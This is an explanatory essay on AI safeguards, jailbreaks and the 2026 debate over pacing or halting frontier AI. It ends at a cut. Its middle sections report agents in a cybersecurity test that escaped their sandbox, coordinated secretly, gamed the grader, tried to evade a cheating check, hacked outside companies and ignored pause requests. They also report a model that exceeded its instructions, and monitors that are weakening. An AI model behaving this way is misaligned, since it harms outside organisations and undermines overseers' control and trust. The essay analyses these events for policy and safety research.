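# Building AI safeguards that resist bypass, and whether companies should slow down to do it

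## What safeguards on AI models do, and what slowing down can mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and fit them with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from doing harm or helping someone do it. Skilled users find ways around these safeguards, and in 2026 some models broke through their developers' limits without being asked to. By September of that year, the heads of several leading companies were saying publicly that development should slow down. Critics replied that slowing down would mostly help China.

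### From training to public release

Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then train it further on tasks. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some tasks involve running code or going online, so a model can affect the outside world during training.

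The next stage is internal deployment, the company's own use of the model. Staff have it write software, run experiments and help build its successor, often before any outsider has seen it. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Because outsiders can't use the model at this stage, the main concern is what the model might do with the access it has. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes internal deployment and the biggest reinforcement learning runs as the company's highest-risk work, because both can put a very capable model within reach of tools, sensitive systems and networks.

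Companies may then release a model in stages, to selected users first and to more people later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a variant of this. On 9 June 2026 the company released two products that shared one underlying model but differed in their safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Claude Fable 5, with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had yet applied, went to the public.

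After releasing a model publicly, a company can still tighten its safeguards or withdraw it, as long as the model runs on servers the company controls. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026 after a US government order. A company loses this option when it releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters.

Some companies have written rules that tie safeguards to these stages. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance. The rule for Critical models rests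 on the view that a sufficiently capable model is dangerous even before anyone outside the company uses it.

### Safeguards and the ways round them

The most familiar safeguard is refusal training, in which developers teach the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it. Access limits reserve a model, or its riskiest abilities, for people the company has vetted. Companies can also search past activity for patterns of misuse they missed at the time. Finally, developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge, by filtering it out of the training data or erasing it from the trained model, so that the model's answers contain less of it when other safeguards fail.

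The last kind of safeguard concerns the model's own conduct. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. Developers try to make this rarer through safety training, which at OpenAI includes training models to be honest about what they have done and discouraging them from exploiting flaws in the graders that score them. OpenAI also uses monitoring, which should catch bad behaviour as it happens, and sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments that limit what a model can reach.

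No single safeguard is reliable, so companies combine several, an approach called defence in depth. An attacker has to defeat every layer, so a mistake in one does not necessarily let the attack succeed. Combining safeguards can also block ordinary users, most visibly with classifiers. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A programmer whose innocent question falls within that margin may get no answer, which is called a false positive.

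A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Usually a person who wants a harmful output looks for a form of request that the safeguards miss. A model can also break its limits while pursuing a harmless task. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own, using tools) had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported that they did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) stressed that nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but acknowledged similar, less severe incidents there too.

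The two cases call for different defences, and a company can be good at one kind and poor at the other. When a person asks for something harmful, a classifier can inspect the request and may recognise the harm. In the July incident, the agents took the harmful step on their own, so a filter on users' requests would have had nothing to block. Such cases call for safety training, monitoring the model's actions and isolating the environment it works in.

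Bypasses by users also differ in breadth. A narrow bypass unlocks a single harmful behaviour, while a universal bypass is one technique that unlocks a wide range of them. Safety teams fear universal bypasses most. A serious attack usually takes several steps, and Anthropic points out in a draft scale for rating bypasses that a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them. The company also recognises minor bypasses, which do little damage because they mostly reach things inside the safety margin.

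On 30 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal bypass for Fable 5, and that making any model fully immune is probably impossible. If that is right, "safeguards that resist bypass" has to mean something weaker than safeguards that nobody ever defeats, perhaps that successful bypasses are rare, difficult and narrow, and that the company finds the serious ones first. People disagree about how much weaker the standard should be, and much of the argument about slowing down depends on that.

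### What there is to slow down

People who want AI companies to slow down may have any of at least five things in mind. Each has an example from 2026.

- Public release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported OpenAI's confirmation on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, for safety reasons.
- Access. Anthropic let only selected organisations use Mythos 5, so the model was in service while most of the world went without it.
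- Internal use. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company said it was pausing internal activities with Astra, a model it had not yet released, wherever they fell short of its new security controls.
- Capability research. Later that month OpenAI reported that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It was moving safety and alignment projects into the new, more secure environments first.
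- Training. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. As of 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs tested how the models behaved.

Four of these examples come from OpenAI, in under eight weeks. Midway through that period, on 3 September, the company released GPT-6 Astra to the public. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, and the first to reach its Critical level in cybersecurity. Whether OpenAI had slowed down depends on whether the term refers to training or public release. The company had slowed training, at least for a while, but it launched the model less than four weeks after first saying it could not rule out Critical capabilities.

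What people mean by slowing down tends to depend on what they fear. If the danger is criminals with a powerful hacking tool, holding back release or limiting access deals with much of it, and training can continue. If the danger is a model that escapes its developers' control, delaying release does much less, because the agents that hacked Hugging Face did so from inside a company's test environment. A company that decides not to release a model may also still use it to build the next one.

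Proposals also differ in strength. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, while a pause halts some defined activity. Amodei asks for pacing, which he wrote "does not mean halting model training". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by employees of AI companies, asks for less than either. It calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development, so that the option exists if the world comes to need it. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* goes furthest, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for going ahead. A person could support all three proposals, but granting the employees' request would fall far short of that prohibition.

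### The demand since 2023

The demand first reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, published its open letter. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by every key developer, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The protocols were meant to ensure that systems following them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

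The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, narrowed the request. The pause would not apply to other AI research or to systems already on the market, and the threshold could be an amount of computing power used in training. The institute answered the objection that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. It also conceded that the regulation and oversight it wanted would take longer than six months to build, so the pause would serve more to start that work than to finish it.

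The leading companies kept training larger models. In 2026, Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. That is a fair objection to pausing for alignment research. It is a weaker objection to the letter's other proposals, which included new regulators, auditing, legal liability and tracking large computing clusters, because none of these required a dangerous model to study.

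In 2026 the calls to slow down spread to the industry itself. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. The employees' statement followed in July, the month of OpenAI's disclosure about its escaped agents. It gathered 1,386 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped to shape the wording. On 12 September Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing, and Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it, all within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that it was not yet clear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pressing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. David Sacks, a former Trump administration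 official, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and dared the companies to do it without waiting for the government.

By the autumn of 2026, few of the people involved still claimed that the safeguards were good enough to stop worrying about. They disagree about whether companies should hold back some step in building or releasing stronger models until they have methods that resist bypass, or keep going and strengthen the safeguards along the way.

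## The case for slowing or stopping until safety methods catch up

People who want AI companies to hold back fall into two camps. Pacers want companies to build stronger models more slowly, so safety work can keep up. Stoppers want a halt to the most ambitious work until its builders can show it is safe. Both camps now argue in light of the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

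OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent is given a flaw in a program and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the purpose was to find out what the models can do, and so which safeguards they need before release. For that reason, the company had left off some of the safeguards used in its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access.

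Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated the agents' behaviour independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. But many tasks unintentionally had no solution that used the specified flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

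On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task left a note where other agents could find it, asking for help. This grew into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would examine their records and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get past this check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so they could have scored full marks by submitting their answers.

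Some agents had meanwhile reached the internet, where they looked for clues about the grader. On 11 July, about 700 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group's research. One held back from harming real infrastructure, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". A few refused outright. One called the hacking "clearly unethical" and stayed out, and another rejected a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would have meant manipulating a person.

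According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a customer's application on Modal's cloud platform. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or its products, and Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

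OpenAI did not stop the attack. A large share of the agents shut down together early on 12 July, for a reason the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July. There had been earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

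The two published accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI says the agents' attempts to look up solutions online were a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's account also covers that reasoning, so the two differ partly in emphasis. The difference still matters for prevention, because securing the answers better would not have deterred agents that already had them.

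How united the agents were is also debatable. Amodei likens them to a "fanatically devoted collective", and some did ruin their chances on their own tasks to gather information for the others. But in OpenAI's account, agents also blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. The US congressman Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, said OpenAI and Anthropic models "indiscriminately hacked" real organisations. That is a poor description of the July attack, because the agents picked Hugging Face for a reason, however misguided.

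The independent investigation had limits, which its report sets out. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no fee, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information. They had no access to the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Other copies of that model had joined the attack, and the investigators warned that its summaries might be too charitable. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the question that matters most for the argument about slowing down.

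### The argument for pacing

Amodei's two reasons for slowing down are the incident and the speed of AI progress. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are getting better at building their successors. He fears that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a similar forecast in *An Alien Mind*, citing internal results that he does not describe. Senior figures at two rival companies therefore agree on this, but outsiders have little means of checking it, and both companies benefit when people believe that their models are improving quickly.

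Amodei argues that a swarm as misaligned as the one in the incident, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He gives no calculation for these figures.

This part of the argument depends on misalignment not shrinking as capability grows, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. More training of that kind would presumably have increased both further. But Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later and more capable model, is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

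Amodei believes companies could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they slowed down and spent even an extra year or two on alignment research before models reached critical levels of capability. He writes that doing such research on the weak models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models, however, misbehave in ways that researchers can examine directly.

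Taken alone, that reasoning could justify putting off a slowdown forever, because next year's models will always be more instructive than this year's. It supports slowing down now only if today's models are capable enough to fail in revealing ways but not yet capable enough for their failures to be catastrophic. Amodei evidently thinks they are, and this period will be short if his figure of 6 to 12 months is about right. His plan for using that time starts with embedded evaluators, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and then among governments.

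Pachocki explains in more detail why present methods may not be enough for future models. A model will meet situations that its training never covered, and developers need it to apply the values they taught it in those situations too. Researchers call this generalisation. Pachocki writes that there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation and that researchers are unlikely to develop one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI.

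He describes two main ways of training for good conduct, each with a known weakness. Developers can reward a model for behaving well while it learns to complete tasks, which works in the average case but depends on how broad the training is. He points out that in the July incident, the agents obeyed a limit on manipulating humans but broke other limits that fell within the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. Developers can also have a model learn good conduct from the text it is trained on. If they then train it hard to achieve difficult goals, it may learn to twist principled-sounding thoughts to justify whatever the goal requires.

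Without a theory, developers have to check how a model behaves. OpenAI's main approach has been to monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. The company tries not to reward or punish what appears there, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other systems, many of which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. He hopes to repair the method, partly by combining it with monitors that read a network's internal activity, but he expects that a lack of confidence in monitoring will increasingly hold back AI progress in general.

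Pachocki concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. OpenAI is nevertheless directing its own research towards recursive self-improvement, because he and his colleagues believe there is no other way to stay at the frontier. He also concedes that concrete progress on alignment has usually been intertwined with general advances in AI. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only once there were reasoning models. This complicates the case for slowing down, since a company that delays new capabilities may also delay the next safety method. Pachocki proposes steering automated research towards safety and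 slowing down where confidence is lacking.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", not for anyone to use them yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces their reasons: AI research may soon be automated, capabilities could then accelerate beyond anyone's control, and competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

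On the first day, 28 July, the list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. A tally that thezvi quoted, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, put the early signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories' views varied widely. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether or when slowing down might be necessary, but thought there should be a plan for it. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that many insiders want a way to slow down, but much weaker evidence that they want to use it now.

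### The argument for stopping

Some advocates of stopping want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at essentially all mental work. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute's website listed about 134,000 signatures by June 2026. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

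The first condition concerns evidence and the second concerns consent, so the prohibition would remain if the public were still opposed, even if a method convinced every researcher. Bengio, quoted in Fortune (2025), signed because he wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or malicious use. No existing safeguard comes close to meeting that standard. The one-sentence statement does not specify who would judge that a consensus existed or how regulators would recognise superintelligence while a company was still building it. The second question may be hard to answer, because even developers, Pachocki reports, find it increasingly difficult to tell exactly how capable their models are.

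Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, make the best-known argument for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers normally improve their designs by studying failures, such as a collapsed bridge, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could learn from a failed superintelligence in this way. Developers train AI systems rather than designing them part by part, so they cannot precisely choose a system's aims or identify them afterwards. If a system had the wrong aims and was far more capable than people, it would have a reason to prevent anyone from correcting it and the ability to do so. Researchers can therefore test their methods only on systems too weak to resist correction, but those methods must work the first time on a system strong enough to resist.

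Pachocki accepts much of this. He too writes that AI is "grown more than designed" and that people cannot be sure how models will act in unfamiliar situations. The stoppers' argument is weakest in assuming a sharp break between systems that people can correct and systems that they can't. If capabilities rise gradually, a dangerous system might fail in serious but recoverable ways, as the agents did in July, and developers could learn from each failure. There will be fewer such chances if capabilities rise faster, so Amodei's claim that AI is now speeding up its own development supports the stoppers' case as well as his own.

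In comments that thezvi reproduced, Soares judged the employees' statement decent but too soft. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that a bridge would be closed immediately if engineers disagreed about it in that way. He also objected to the hope of using extra time to "develop security measures", which he considers futile once recursive self-improvement is really under way. He thinks the power to slow or stop AI development should be used to keep the world from ever reaching that point.

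Senator Bernie Sanders demands a prohibition similar to the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, along with a mandatory pause for companies. Amodei started with a commitment that his own company could make voluntarily.

### Where pacers and stoppers disagree

Both camps think that present methods are inadequate for much stronger models, but they disagree about whether the present path can lead to safe ones. Amodei thinks it can, given enough care and time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster, because developers can change the odds by how they train, inspect and hold back their models. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that such care helps only if its results carry over from weak systems to strong ones, and that nobody will find out whether they do until it is too late to try again. Since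 there is no theory of generalisation, neither side can prove its case. Evidence that alignment methods keep working through several large jumps in capability would support Amodei's view, while repeated failures after such jumps would support the case for stopping.

The two camps also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Under the employees' proposal, development continues at its present speed until someone makes the case for slowing or stopping it. The Statement on Superintelligence would instead prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Pachocki's safety bars fall in between. A company would have to show that it had met the bar before scaling further, but it would not have to settle in advance whether superintelligence can ever be safe.

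Whether developers should have to prove safety or critics should have to prove danger depends partly on how serious a mistake could be. If developers can correct most failures, requiring proof of safety in advance gives up a great deal for little gain. But if a single failure could be final, it makes no sense to wait for critics to prove the danger, because the first proof might be the disaster itself. Most failures observed so far were correctable. Advocates of stopping can accept this and still hold their position, because their argument is about systems that do not exist yet.

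### From failing safeguards to slowing down

The July incident is the most vivid evidence that safeguards fail, but it supports slowing down less than it first appears to, because many of OpenAI's safeguards were not in use. Its classifiers, automatic review of agents' actions and chain-of-thought monitoring did not cover these tests. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

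If that is correct, OpenAI could have prevented most of the harm with tools it already had. It could also have acted on the warnings of May and June. It did not need a year of new research to extend monitoring to every test and give someone a clear duty to stop a suspicious run. On this reading, the incident is a stronger argument for better practice inside companies than for slower progress across the industry.

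There are reasons to discount OpenAI's reassurance. OpenAI tested the monitoring system it had in August, after it had used the investigation to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. A monitor will usually do well against an incident that its designers have just studied. The sandbox, an important safeguard that was in use at the time, also failed. OpenAI had tested and validated it, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. Most importantly, the monitoring that OpenAI says would have caught the agents depends on reading their chains of thought, which Pachocki says is becoming less reliable. A company might fix everything that went wrong in July and still be unable to detect the same conduct in a model two generations later.

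The failure of current safeguards justifies slowing down now only if capabilities are growing faster than safeguards improve and less drastic fixes are not enough. Pachocki's evidence on monitoring supports both points for coming models better than the incident does. That evidence makes a stronger case for tying each increase in capability to working safeguards than for slowing every company by the same amount. thezvi held roughly this view before the incident. He opposed a general forced slowdown but wanted any company that could not pass safety requirements to pause frontier training until it could. After the incident, he thought that OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix its models, and that Anthropic and others should check whether they had to do the same.

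Such a rule could come close to Amodei's idea of pacing, in which companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators confirm that they have. How much it slowed companies down would depend on how quickly safeguards improved. A company could continue at nearly full speed if its methods kept up, but would have to wait if it could no longer tell what its models were doing. Yudkowsky and Soares would still object that passing such a test with today's models reveals little about a system able to defeat the test.

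## The case for continuing to develop and release

Requiring working safeguards for each increase in capability would hold back at least some models, and many people think that would be a mistake. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* reports that President Trump has also rejected one, for fear of losing ground to China. Others worry about the benefits people would lose. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

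Opponents also make arguments about safety and about the motives of the companies that now want to slow down. These arguments rest on partly different premises, so each needs its own answer.

### Learning from use

OpenAI has long argued that developers learn to make AI safe partly by releasing it, a policy it calls iterative deployment. In an undated statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. Developers would make each system safe by learning from the one before, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AI were instead going to jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, developers could only practise for that moment, and they would treat present systems with more caution than those systems seemed to need. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it initially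 withheld for fear of misuse.

Supporters of continued release argue that developers can test only for failures somebody has thought of. Users bring tasks and intentions that nobody at the company foresaw, and each new failure can become a test, and then a safeguard, for the next model. Each release has to be a small step, so that no single surprise is too damaging and society has time to adapt.

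OpenAI's most recent evidence comes from *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). The company had given some staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past its restrictions. Once it published results on a public site after being told to report them only inside the company. Another time it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught any of this behavior.

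OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session, because actions that each look acceptable can add up to an unacceptable result. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. The company judged all the misconduct they missed to be low in severity, although it included a failed attempt to enter other employees' computing environments. OpenAI then restored limited access, and concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

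The episode is good evidence for that conclusion but weaker evidence for wide release, because a company learns from use only if someone is monitoring it and is willing to intervene. OpenAI found the failures while a limited group was using the model under supervision, and had to stop that use to fix them. A day after publishing this account, it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which its agents had carried out during tests that the monitoring did not cover.

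A defender of public release could answer that employees are a poor sample of users. They rarely try to misuse their own company's model, whereas some members of the public will try persistently and in ways that no hired tester would think of. Hired red-teamers can only partly replace this advantage of release. But the public is also exposed to the harm when someone discovers a dangerous use. Relying on the public to find failures is reasonable if the failures are small and the company can quickly withdraw or repair the model. It is much worse if a first failure could be catastrophic, or if the model is open-weight.

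Advocates of stopping also object, more fundamentally, that lessons from weak models may not apply to strong ones. OpenAI partly concedes this, describing what it learns from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company* reports a different objection from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who pointed out that the company had released GPT-2 gradually and shared what it learned at each stage. That cautious release was itself iterative deployment, so OpenAI was wrong to treat it as the opposite.

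The argument therefore still supports releasing models in small, reversible steps. It doesn't show that the steps should come quickly, and OpenAI's leaders no longer use it to argue for speed. Altman said that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", as ABC News reported, and that pacing would be worth the considerable cost of monitoring and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. By 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI could become, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

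OpenAI still intends to learn by building. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, includes among its main goals building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem". This extends learning from use considerably, since the company would rely on a powerful model to help work out whether such models can be trusted. Stopping before the automated researcher exists would give up a valuable tool if people can check its work, but if they can't, they may have no way of telling whether its safety methods are sound.

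### Building resilience instead

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start instead from the premise that society can adapt to AI as it has to other powerful technologies. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They object to treating it, whether out of hope or fear, as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, but they don't mean that its effects will be small.

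According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, they oppose AI safety laws they consider overly aggressive, such as the 2024 bill that California's governor vetoed. They do not object to laws aimed at the present harms of generative AI, such as deepfakes. Part of their reasoning is that measures designed now for superintelligence would be aimed at the wrong target if it ever arrived.

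In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI really is normal. He accepted much of what the two researchers had written about jobs and growth, but not their view of the dangers. Models develop capabilities that even their developers did not expect, and Thompson thinks this justifies extraordinary government action, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

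Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They compared restrictions on AI with the control of nuclear weapons, which has been enormously expensive but partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They argued that AI has no such bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep a dangerous capability scarce for longer, a government would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, and a single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could still end that scarcity.

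Supporters of continued development and release would put the effort into resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm of any origin. In cybersecurity, automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders used the same tools and had better access to the systems they were testing, so the tools became a core part of defence. In biology, a person with dangerous advice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic biological products and track access to dangerous materials without regulating AI.

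In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that catastrophic misuse is a real danger and could kill thousands or millions of people. But she thinks a strict regime for keeping capable models out of circulation would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

The pacers' best reply starts from Kapoor and Narayanan's own concessions. They write that the early internet upset the balance between attack and defence so badly that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, and they say that governments have done little to prepare. They also accept that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders more time. Together, these points make a decent case for short delays. If a hospital needs six months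 to repair its systems and holding back a model gives it three, the delay is still worthwhile, provided that the hospital uses the time. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues granted that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", although they warned against making the status quo a goal in itself.

Their claim about bottlenecks is also open to challenge. The Conversation article that EconoTimes reprinted points out that AI depends on scarce advanced chips and massive data centres, which give governments leverage. Both sides can be partly right, because controlling hardware could slow the training of new frontier models but would do much less to stop people from using a model whose weights they had already downloaded.

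Resilience offers some protection against misaligned models as well as criminals. Hugging Face itself locked out the last of OpenAI's agents in July, though only after they had broken in. Whether such defences would hold against much stronger systems depends on how suddenly those systems arrive. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement.

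Narayanan does not think such a break is close. In September 2026, commenting on an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's work AI had automated, he noted that the highest level of automation was still at zero. He expects people to keep doing the work between well-defined tasks, and he welcomes this bottleneck because it gives them chances to supervise the process. A closed loop in which AI improves itself without people could destroy that control. He thinks regulators should target this loop, which he considers more important and tractable than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses.

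This brings him surprisingly close to Amodei and Pachocki, who also fear an AI research process that people can no longer follow. They disagree mainly about how soon this could happen. Amodei believes AI is already drastically speeding up its own development. Kapoor and colleagues argue that most measurements use tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress on open-ended work is much slower. In their first trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. Because models are improving so quickly, a single trial can't settle the question for long, and the group plans to repeat it regularly.

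*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, sits between the two camps. It favours moving resources away from the riskiest research and towards making further automation safer, or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster. It expresses uncertainty about whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially if governments regulate badly, so it proposes targeting only development work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.

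The case for resilience is persuasive against any plan that relies on keeping a capability scarce for years. It is much less persuasive against delaying a model for a few months while defenders prepare, or against limits on self-improving AI, which Narayanan himself is open to regulating.

### The overhang argument

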